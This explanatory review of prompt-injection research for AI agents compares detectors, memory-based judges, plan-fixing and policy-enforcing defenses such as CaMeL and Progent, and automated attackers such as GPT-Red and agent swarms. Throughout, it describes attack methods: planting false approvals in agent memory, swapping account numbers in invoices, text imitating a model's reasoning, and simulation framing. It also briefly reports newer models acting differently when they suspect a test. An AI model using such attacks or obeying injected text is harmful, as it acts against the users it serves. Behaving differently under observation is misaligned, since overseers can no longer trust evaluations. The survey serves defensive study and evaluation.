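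The developers trained this model with reinforcement learning. The judge receives a reward for each correct decision. The memory manager receives a reward for the current decision and smaller rewards for later decisions, since a detail that seems unimportant now may matter several steps later.

In the first test, the attacker is the user, who leads the agent through a series of tool calls that together do harm. For example, the agent finds a confidential document, looks up an outside contact and emails them the document. The adaptive attacker knows how ShadowMem works and adds text meant to plant a false authorization in its memory, make its judge approve everything, or both. The table shows attack success rates and, in the last column, utility.

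| Version | Original attack | Aimed at memory | Aimed at judge | Aimed at both | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and judge, untrained | 0.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained judge without memory | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 77.8% |
| ShadowMem, both trained | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 94.4% |

The untrained version stopped every original attack only because it rejected everything, including harmless tasks. The adapted text caused it to record false claims of approval as facts. After training, the memory manager recorded the same claims as warning signs, which helped the judge. All the attack rates in the table are multiples of 1/24, so the increase from 8.3% to 12.5% may come from a single test case.

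The developers then let the attacker read the judge's reasons for each rejection and the contents of the security memory. With a strong coding agent writing the attacks, the success rate rose to 16.7% when the attacker saw only the reasons and 25.0% when it saw both. The successful texts now offered harmless explanations for each suspicious fact before the memory manager could record it, rather than giving orders to the defense as before. To get a confidential file deleted, for instance, the attacker claimed that it was an outdated copy and that colleagues had already received the approved version, neither of which ShadowMem could check.

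In the second test, the malicious text was in tool results, as in the calendar example, and none of the adaptive attacks succeeded against the trained version. The security memory contains the user's real request, which the attacker can't alter, so an unrelated action is easier to detect. This result is strong for a developer's own test, because even the attacker who could read the defense's memory failed. But the developers did not test poisoning of the agent's ordinary long-term memory. If a false record from an earlier session made the stranger's address look like the user's preference, the judge might detect no conflict with the request.

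### Why single-session tests miss delayed effects

AgentDojo and similar benchmarks run one task and then check whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Suppose the assistant ignores the stranger's request to send an email but saves the stranger's address as a contact to copy on invitations. The benchmark would count the defense as successful because no unwanted email was sent. A proper test would have to examine the memory, remove the calendar entry, and give the agent new tasks in later sessions.

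Testing only one later session can also make the risk look too small. Pulipaka and colleagues found that when a later task was unrelated to the false memory, the memory manager retrieved it 13% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini acted on it in 17% of those cases. That is a chance of about 2% per task, so a test with one later task would almost always miss the problem. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action over 50 tasks would be about 67%. The true figure could be lower, since the memory manager may never retrieve the false memory for some kinds of task.

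Poisoned records can survive continued use. MemPoison still succeeded in 90% to 95% of cases after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory system merged, updated or deleted records. Reusable procedures could get worse over time. Dash and colleagues point out that an agent that improves its own procedures may treat a planted step as proven because it ran without an error, and then build other steps around it.

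Storage also obscures where a record came from. A detector may check the calendar entry as untrusted data, but when the agent later retrieves a memory based on it, the text looks like the agent's existing knowledge. Dash and colleagues write that current systems have no robust way to track the origin of stored records. A defense that only checks new tool results can therefore miss the poisoned record when the agent retrieves it, whereas a limit on which addresses the agent may email would still apply.

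## Do rules enforced outside the model hold?

System-level defenses, in which ordinary software limits what an agent can do, have so far resisted attacks better than most defenses that depend on how a model responds to the attacker's text. When Ma and colleagues ran one adaptive attack against ten defenses on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 0% to 8% of cases against the four system-level defenses and in 15% to 49% against the other six. However, this attack was weaker than the attacks that broke most detectors and trained models. Some system-level defenses also stop the agent from doing much of its work.

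### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a defense from 2025, divides the agent's work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, which ordinary software runs. The other reads the data that the tools return and extracts facts from it, but can't call tools.

Suppose the user again asks who else is coming to the networking event on 26 May. The first model might write this program:

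1. Search the calendar for the event and store the result as *entry*.
2. Have the second model list the guests named in *entry* and store the list as *names*.
3. Show *names* to the user.

The stranger's request for an email reaches the second model in step 2 and may hijack it completely. But that model can only supply a value for *names*, and the program continues to step 3 whatever the value is. No step sends an email, and the model that could have added such a step never receives the entry. The attack success rate is therefore zero for every possible text, including any that a longer search would find.

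A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. If the user asks the assistant to email the guest list to the organizer, whose address is in the calendar entry, the plan already includes an email, so the stranger only has to change the address. CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, software checks these records against a policy, which might require that an email address come from the user. If the address came from the entry instead, the software can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

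FIDES, another system from 2025, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before the agent acts. Someone has to label the data sources in advance. If a developer forgets a label, the deployed version of FIDES treats the data as trusted (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*).

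### Rules that can change during the task

A program written in advance doesn't suit a task whose steps become clear only along the way. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each tool call against a list of rules. The rules cover the tool's name and arguments, so one might allow Slack messages only to the user's own account. Software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone and can propose changes after the agent has read some data.

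Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for all possible values, checks this condition. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

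In Progent's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to expand to allow reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to messages sent to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if the injection leads the policy-writing model to propose a rule that allows this forwarding, the solver detects that the rule would expand the policy.

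But the solver can't determine which expansion the user wants, because both requests came from text in an email, so the approver has to decide. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. Progent still reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. With automatic approval the solver's check blocks nothing, so the low rate came from the rules and from a policy-writing model that the attack seldom manipulated. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

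### Why the study of twelve defenses left CaMeL out

Nasr and colleagues skipped CaMeL and two similar defenses because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. In a scenario like the guest-list question, the user's request determines the steps, but the attack only succeeds if the agent takes an extra one. Trying 800 texts would have wasted computing time because none of them could change the plan.

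The study's reason follows directly from CaMeL's design, although five of the study's authors also helped develop CaMeL and might be suspected of sparing their own work. According to the study, such defenses are not a complete solution, since they suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility.

The omission counts in favor of these defenses, because their resistance to added steps doesn't depend on how hard anyone searches for an attack. It also exposes a weakness in the benchmark. If the request alone determines the steps in nearly every scenario, attacks will almost never succeed against a defense that fixes the steps in advance, even if that defense would fail or be useless on a task like Alice's to-do list. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such defenses on scenarios where the right steps depend partly on the data. Their reason for skipping CaMeL doesn't apply to Progent,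 whose rules can change after the agent has read the attacker's text.

### Ten defenses against a black-box attacker

Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to test CaMeL, Progent and two other system-level defenses, DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT has a language model plan the agent's steps from the user's request and check during the task whether the agent is following the plan. ROPE, which Ma and other members of the team developed, blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content rather than from the user. The team also tested two defenses that change the prompt and four that filter the data.

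AutoDojo's attacker starts with attack texts from earlier research, tests each on several user requests, and ranks them by how many of those requests end with the agent taking the malicious action. A language model proposes what kind of defense might explain the ranking and writes a new text, which is added to the ranking. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the highest-ranked text that the model wrote. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 cases from three of AgentDojo's environments. The utility figures are for runs without an attack.

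| Defense | Static attack | AutoDojo | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

In the paper's opening figure, Progent is the only one of five defenses with low success rates for static attacks that AutoDojo didn't weaken. In the full results, AutoDojo didn't weaken CaMeL or ROPE either. Progent's rate stayed near 8%, well above the 1.0% its developers measured with a different agent model and more of AgentDojo's tasks.

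DRIFT did worse under the adaptive attack, including on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the language model that checks the agent's steps, because an attacker can try to persuade it, much as they would try to get past a filter.

AutoDojo has to return a newly written text even when the static one works better, whereas a real attacker could use whichever worked better for each goal. The small declines for Progent and ROPE therefore don't mean that adapting the attack made it harmless. For Progent and DRIFT, Ma and colleagues also saved money by using one language model to write the rules and plans during the search and another, GPT-4o, in the final test. The attacker was adapting to a slightly different defense from the one in the final test, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

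CaMeL's result is the most convincing of the four because the system's design explains it. Across five agent models, AutoDojo succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8% of cases, and every success was in the travel environment. These successes may have occurred because some of AgentDojo's malicious goals require only a text reply, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent.

### When the user leaves the action to the data

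Attacks succeed more often when more of the user's task depends on the data the agent reads. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks into three groups. In the first, the request specifies both the action and its details, such as changing the user's address to one she types in. In the second, the request specifies the action, but a detail comes from the data, as when she asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. In the third, the action also comes from the data, as with Alice's to-do list. The table shows how often AutoDojo succeeded in each group on GPT-4o-mini.

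| Defense | Action and details in the request | Details left to the data | Action left to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With no defense or with a detector, the rate rises steeply from left to right. When a user tells the agent to do whatever a list contains, the malicious action can be one more item on the list, which gives a detector little basis for flagging it.

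The system-level defenses don't show this steep rise. On many tasks where the data determines what action to take, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read information, so they block the attacker's action however the attack is worded. The rules may also block the action the user intended, so these defenses are safe on such tasks partly because they stop the agent from completing them.

The figures in the last column come from only 24 cases, built from four user tasks, and Progent didn't do as well with every model. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate on these tasks from 4.2% to 20.8%, or from one case to five. Five cases are too few to establish a weakness, but these are tasks where one would expect one, since Progent's rules have to expand in response to untrusted text.

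### Attacking the model that writes the rules

An attacker who can't get past Progent's rules might try to change them. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that presents the malicious action as harmless, already authorized and necessary for the user's task. They wanted the policy-writing model to add a rule allowing that action. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer, and let it expand the rules.

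The experiment combined eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every malicious goal, and it was run three times. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Environment | No defense, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

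The adapted attack did slightly better than the static one in banking and worse in Slack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording meant for the policy-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the injections. If so, the low success rate is partly due to a poor attack. The workspace result can't be used to judge Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defense.

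Progent's developers had already run adaptive attacks on the policy-writing model, using GPT-4o and approving every expansion. Narisetty and colleagues report that those attacks succeeded in about 0.5% to 4.2% of cases. The newer results agree with these, and they come from a different team that used a much weaker model. But that team works for a company that builds security tools of this type, and its study hasn't been peer-reviewed.

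More importantly, Narisetty and colleagues tried a single handwritten template and didn't revise it after it failed. DataSentinel had also withstood a handwritten attack before DataFlip got past it. A fair test of Progent would search for a text that makes the agent follow the injected instruction and the policy-writing model allow the action, as Zhan and colleagues did with agents and detectors. Narisetty and colleagues say the important tests still to run are an optimized attack and an attack that uses only permitted actions.

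### What an attacker can still do

The easiest attack may be to change a detail the agent uses without changing the steps it takes. In one of AutoDojo's cases, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker rewrote the injected part of the file as an ordinary invoice that listed the attacker's account number, and GPT-4o-mini, protected by PIGuard, paid it. A fixed plan wouldn't have prevented this, since the user had asked for a payment. A rule about arguments helps only if it specifies the right account. Progent checks an argument's value but not its source, so the model that writes its policies would have to identify the right account number.

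CaMeL and ROPE can stop such a payment because the number came from a file that outsiders can write to. However, the number on a genuine bill comes from the same file, so the software must either refuse both payments or ask the user, who has to know the correct number herself. In 36 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that Ma and colleagues used, the request also leaves at least one detail for the agent to find in the data.

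Asking the user for approval also gives the attacker a chance to deceive the user. A person who sees many approval requests may start to accept them without reading, and an injection can supply a plausible reason to accept the request the attacker needs. Progent's guarantee applies only between approvals, so one careless approval can undo it.

Rules about tool calls also don't protect the content of a reply. In the guest-list program, the stranger can't send an email but can make the second model return false names or a message urging the user to write to the stranger. Progent's developers exclude from its scope both attacks on text output and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product over other valid options.

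Private information can leak without a forbidden tool call. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which relied on errors that the attacker triggered. For instance, if an attacker can cause an error only when a private document has a certain property, whether a later step runs may reveal whether the document has that property.

Any defense that tracks the origin of data also depends on correct labels. If the user pastes a stranger's text into her own request, the software will treat it as hers. The labels can also be wrong if an agent's memory doesn't record where its contents came from.

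### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers reported a modest loss of utility. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues ran the developers' code and policies on five other models and measured losses of 25 to 51 percentage points. The largest loss was on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed 89.5% of tasks without a defense and 38.6% with CaMeL. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace environment, which might explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. DeepSeek-v4-Flash was the most capable of the five models on these tasks, so weak models can't fully explain the larger losses.

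Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3.5 points in the same tests. With the small model that Narisetty and colleagues used, however, it lowered utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The losses in task completion are even greater on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and everyday assistance. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of its tasks with no defense and 6.7% with Progent. Even with Progent, AutoDojo succeeded in 12.7% of cases. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because each environment needs its own detailed policies. They cite the AgentDyn paper's finding that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no user tasks with any model.

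ROPE did far better on this benchmark. With it, GPT-4o-mini still completed 43.3% of tasks, and AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases. ROPE restricts only the sensitive arguments of a tool call and lets the agent plan as it goes, which suggests that developers can enforce rules outside the model without giving up most of the agent's usefulness. But AutoDojo and ROPE come from overlapping teams, and an attacker who knew ROPE's rules could look for harmful actions that they permit.

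## Are the newest models robust by themselves?

Rules enforced outside the model would matter less if the model reliably ignored injected instructions. Developers now train models on attacks that automated attackers find, and the newest models resist far more of these attacks than models from 2024 did. But in a November 2026 test, even the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, failed in about a third of scenarios when a swarm of attacker agents running on the same model had 320 tries.

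### Training Gemini on successful attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind hardened Gemini 2.5. In its tests, a conversation contains private information, such as a passport number, and an attacker injects text meant to make the model send that information through an email or a calendar event. The attacker doesn't know the private information, so the same text has to work across many conversations. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defense, finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

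The researchers built the training data in three steps. They generated conversations with a wide range of tools and private data. They then ran automated attacks to find texts that worked, and used those to generate thousands more. Finally, to get a good response to each attack, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the attack failed and the model still did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and also trained it with reinforcement learning.

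The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows attack success rates before and after training, with each search rerun against each model. TAP and the actor-critic search produce ordinary sentences, while the beam search adds strings of random tokens.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar event, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
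| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but mostly because random tokens almost stopped working. TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool. The training data came from the same three search methods used in the test, so the test doesn't measure how Gemini 2.5 would do against other kinds of attack.

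The researchers also replayed 1,799 prompts containing texts optimized against Gemini 2.0. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on the new model. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had used only this static test.

In the calendar test, a warning not to reveal private information helped more than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded in 10.8% of cases on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning gets in the way when a user wants to share private information, and the researchers suspect it would work less well against more complex attacks.

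### A public competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of her urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out.

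The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successes continued at a roughly steady rate, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

More capable models were not reliably more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues think how a developer trains a model matters more for robustness than the model's general ability.

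They also replayed a sample of successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

The participants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed. A stranger sending a calendar invitation would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That bound applies to the attacks tried in the competition, and a stronger search could exceed it.

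Gray Swan held five more rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has since organized a larger contest against complete commercial agents. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these attacks are static when reused on a new model, like the old attack texts that made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was.

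### GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date as models learn to resist it, so OpenAI trained a model to find new ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and used self-play, with several defenders learning at the same time.

In each round, software picks a task, a defender and a place for the injection, such as the description of a calendar entry. The attacker receives a goal, the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It writes an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Often it can see the probabilities of the defender's output tokens. The software rejects the attacker's final text if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that an outsider couldn't edit.

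The defender then continues its task with the final text in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender earns a reward for both ignoring the injection and completing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing to act.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to probe each one. The full training run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

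Wallace and colleagues also tested whether a model becomes more robust when the attacker it trains against learns too, a question the tests of SecAlign had left open. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model separately against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could revise its texts, and an attacker that trained alongside the model. The last produced the most robust model. However, the experiment measured resistance to instructions in the user's or developer's messages, not in tool results.

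GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In Gray Swan's scenarios, it had a higher success rate against GPT-5.1 than the human participants did. It also attacked an agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes orders on Slack. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

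OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a copy of the Gray Swan scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts on the new model, and none of the old human attacks worked. GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest tests, for which Wallace and colleagues had set aside GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task, including coding. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the group.

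Training also helped against text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which was the most effective strategy in the Gray Swan competition. When such text appeared in a chat message, GPT-5.1 resisted it 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9% of the time. But most of these tests used attacks from GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training data, so they show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red but give less evidence about other attackers.

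### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers also report how often attacks succeed after repeated attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat. The rest come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

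| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.8% in 15 |
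| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.0% in 15 |

Only the last four rows come from the same test. In that test, Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor and about ten times better than Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. But the figures stop at 15 attempts, and a low attack success rate at that point doesn't guarantee a low rate after hundreds. On Opus 4.5, the rate nearly doubled between 10 and 100 attempts.

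GPT-5.6 did not do meaningfully better than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's own test with GPT-Red showed steady improvement from one model to the next. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have run the models with different settings. Still, this result would be expected if training on GPT-Red's attacks mainly helps against similar attacks.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing and on safeguards outside the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without the outside safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts on Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

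Attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal, partly because OpenAI had said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker had succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments before safeguards took effect. Opus 5 was tested in Anthropic's own software, which may include safeguards, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the model.

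Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. Compared with other recent Claude models, they more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its results on prompt-injection tests could also overstate its robustness.

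### A swarm of attacker agents

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether low scores on existing tests meant that models had become robust. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they built 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the booking tool returns text meant to make the agent record blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health tracker.

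The goals were deliberately harmless, to test whether a model ignores instructions in data rather than whether it recognizes something dangerous. An assistant shouldn't follow an instruction in a booking confirmation to enter health readings. Harmless actions can also add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they amount to ransomware.

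The attacker is a swarm of eight teams, each with two agents. Each agent can try up to 20 texts, so the swarm makes at most 320 queries per scenario. Agents post notes for teammates, read summaries of other teams' notes and look up the best texts found so far. Each team starts with a suggested strategy from a collection the researchers built by attacking an older Gemini model. The search stops as soon as one text succeeds.

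The swarm also learns from partial success. A tool call earns 0.4 points for using the right tool and up to 0.6 for its arguments. With three arguments, each is worth up to 0.2. If the agent gets two values right and includes the third argument with the wrong value, it scores 0.82. An attack counts as successful only above 0.99, but the attackers can see from a score of 0.82 that they are close.

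The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the swarm. The first three columns of figures give results after 150 queries, with a different model running the attacker agents in each. The last column gives results for the strongest attacker with its full budget.

| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 |
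|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The three open-weight models, in the last three rows, failed in almost every scenario even though they do well on tests of general ability. Argon was by far the most resistant. The weaker Gemini attackers never beat it within 150 queries, but Argon's own agents beat it in 13 scenarios within that limit and in another 21 by the end of their budget. Since most of these successes came after the first 150 queries, a larger budget would probably have produced more. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues' searches had usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries.

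### What a stronger attacker does differently

Argon's agents checked the shared list of best texts more often, so they converged on promising ideas sooner. They were also better at making the malicious action look like a step the user's task required, and at rewording texts to avoid suspicion.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models with greater general cybersecurity skills are better attackers. Argon scored 87.4% on a test of exploiting software flaws, far above the other attackers, and was also the best at injection. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were about equally good at attacking Argon, even though GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same test and Kimi K3 only 32.2%. The evidence for this link therefore depends heavily on Argon's results. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also little better as an attacker than Gemini 3.6 Flash, and most of the gain came with Argon.

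A better setup can help an attacker as much as a better model. A swarm of Argon agents that started with no strategies but added new ones as it found successful texts beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95% of scenarios within 150 queries, compared with 66% in the main test. The study doesn't report this setup with Argon as the defender, so Argon might have resisted less often against a swarm that added strategies this way.

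Attackers also do better when they can see the defender's reasoning. Within 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Argon in 8% of scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning and in none when the reasoning was hidden.

These results don't show how often an outside attacker could make a commercial assistant cause harm. The researchers switched off the safeguards that Google adds outside its Gemini models, and Argon might have resisted harmful goals more often. Such an attacker would also rarely receive a score for each attempt.

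In a test closer to a real product, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, with its safeguards on, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, their method succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 queries, compared with 2 for an existing open-source attack. In the harmless scenarios, without safeguards, the swarm running on GLM-5.3 had succeeded against the same model about 89% of the time within 150 queries. The safeguards, the harmful goals and the smaller query budget could all have contributed to the difference, and no test separates their effects.

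### Are models becoming robust, or are attackers falling behind?

Newer models mostly do better against the same attacker, as they should if models are becoming robust. With Argon attacking, resistance after 150 queries rose from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Argon itself. Opus 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test. This improvement makes attacks harder and keeps some weaker attackers from breaking Argon, at least within 150 queries.

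This robustness may last only until attackers improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash was attacking, but the same model resisted in only 31% against Argon. OpenAI saw a similar pattern during self-play, where later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender.

The same four Gemini models played both attacker and defender, so the results also show what happens when both sides improve together. If attackers kept pace with defenders, every model should resist its own attacks at about the same rate. Within 150 queries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted itself in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. Defenders therefore gained a large lead between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash and have roughly kept it since.

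That is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that every gain in defense disappears as soon as attackers catch up. But it comes from four models by one developer, all attacked with the same kind of search. Argon also differs from the Flash models in more than its resistance training, so we can't tell how much that training contributed.

Anyone who relies on a particular model is safer planning around the less hopeful reading. A developer can test a new model against its best attacker before release, as Google and OpenAI do, but the model stays in use while better attackers appear. If the calendar assistant ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a test with the attackers available at the model's release would have been a poor predictor of how the assistant would do against Argon.

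## What must a robustness claim show to be believed?

No test can try every text an attacker might write, so unless a defense's design rules an attack out, a test can only show that certain attackers failed. Nasr and colleagues therefore say that a robustness claim should rest on testers having tried as hard as possible to break the defense and failed. Readers can believe the claim only if they can check how hard the testers tried.

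### A search that found nothing

A failed attack may reveal nothing about the defense. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, present a training method in which a model writes its own tool-use tasks, solves them and then writes injections for some of the tool results. A copy of the model learns to behave as if the injections weren't there, by minimizing

L = average over tasks of Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ), summed over the tokens i of the solution

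where qᵢ is the original model's probability distribution for the next token on clean data, and pᵢ is the copy's distribution on data that may contain an injection. KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. On Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, the training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered utility by only one percentage point.

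Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that Yin and colleagues had designed for targets where attacks rarely succeed. For most combinations of model and defense, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero, so the attacker never learned which texts were better. Dhouib and colleagues wrote that a failed search is not evidence of robustness. They left the runs out of their results rather than report a success rate of zero, and claimed robustness only against static attacks.

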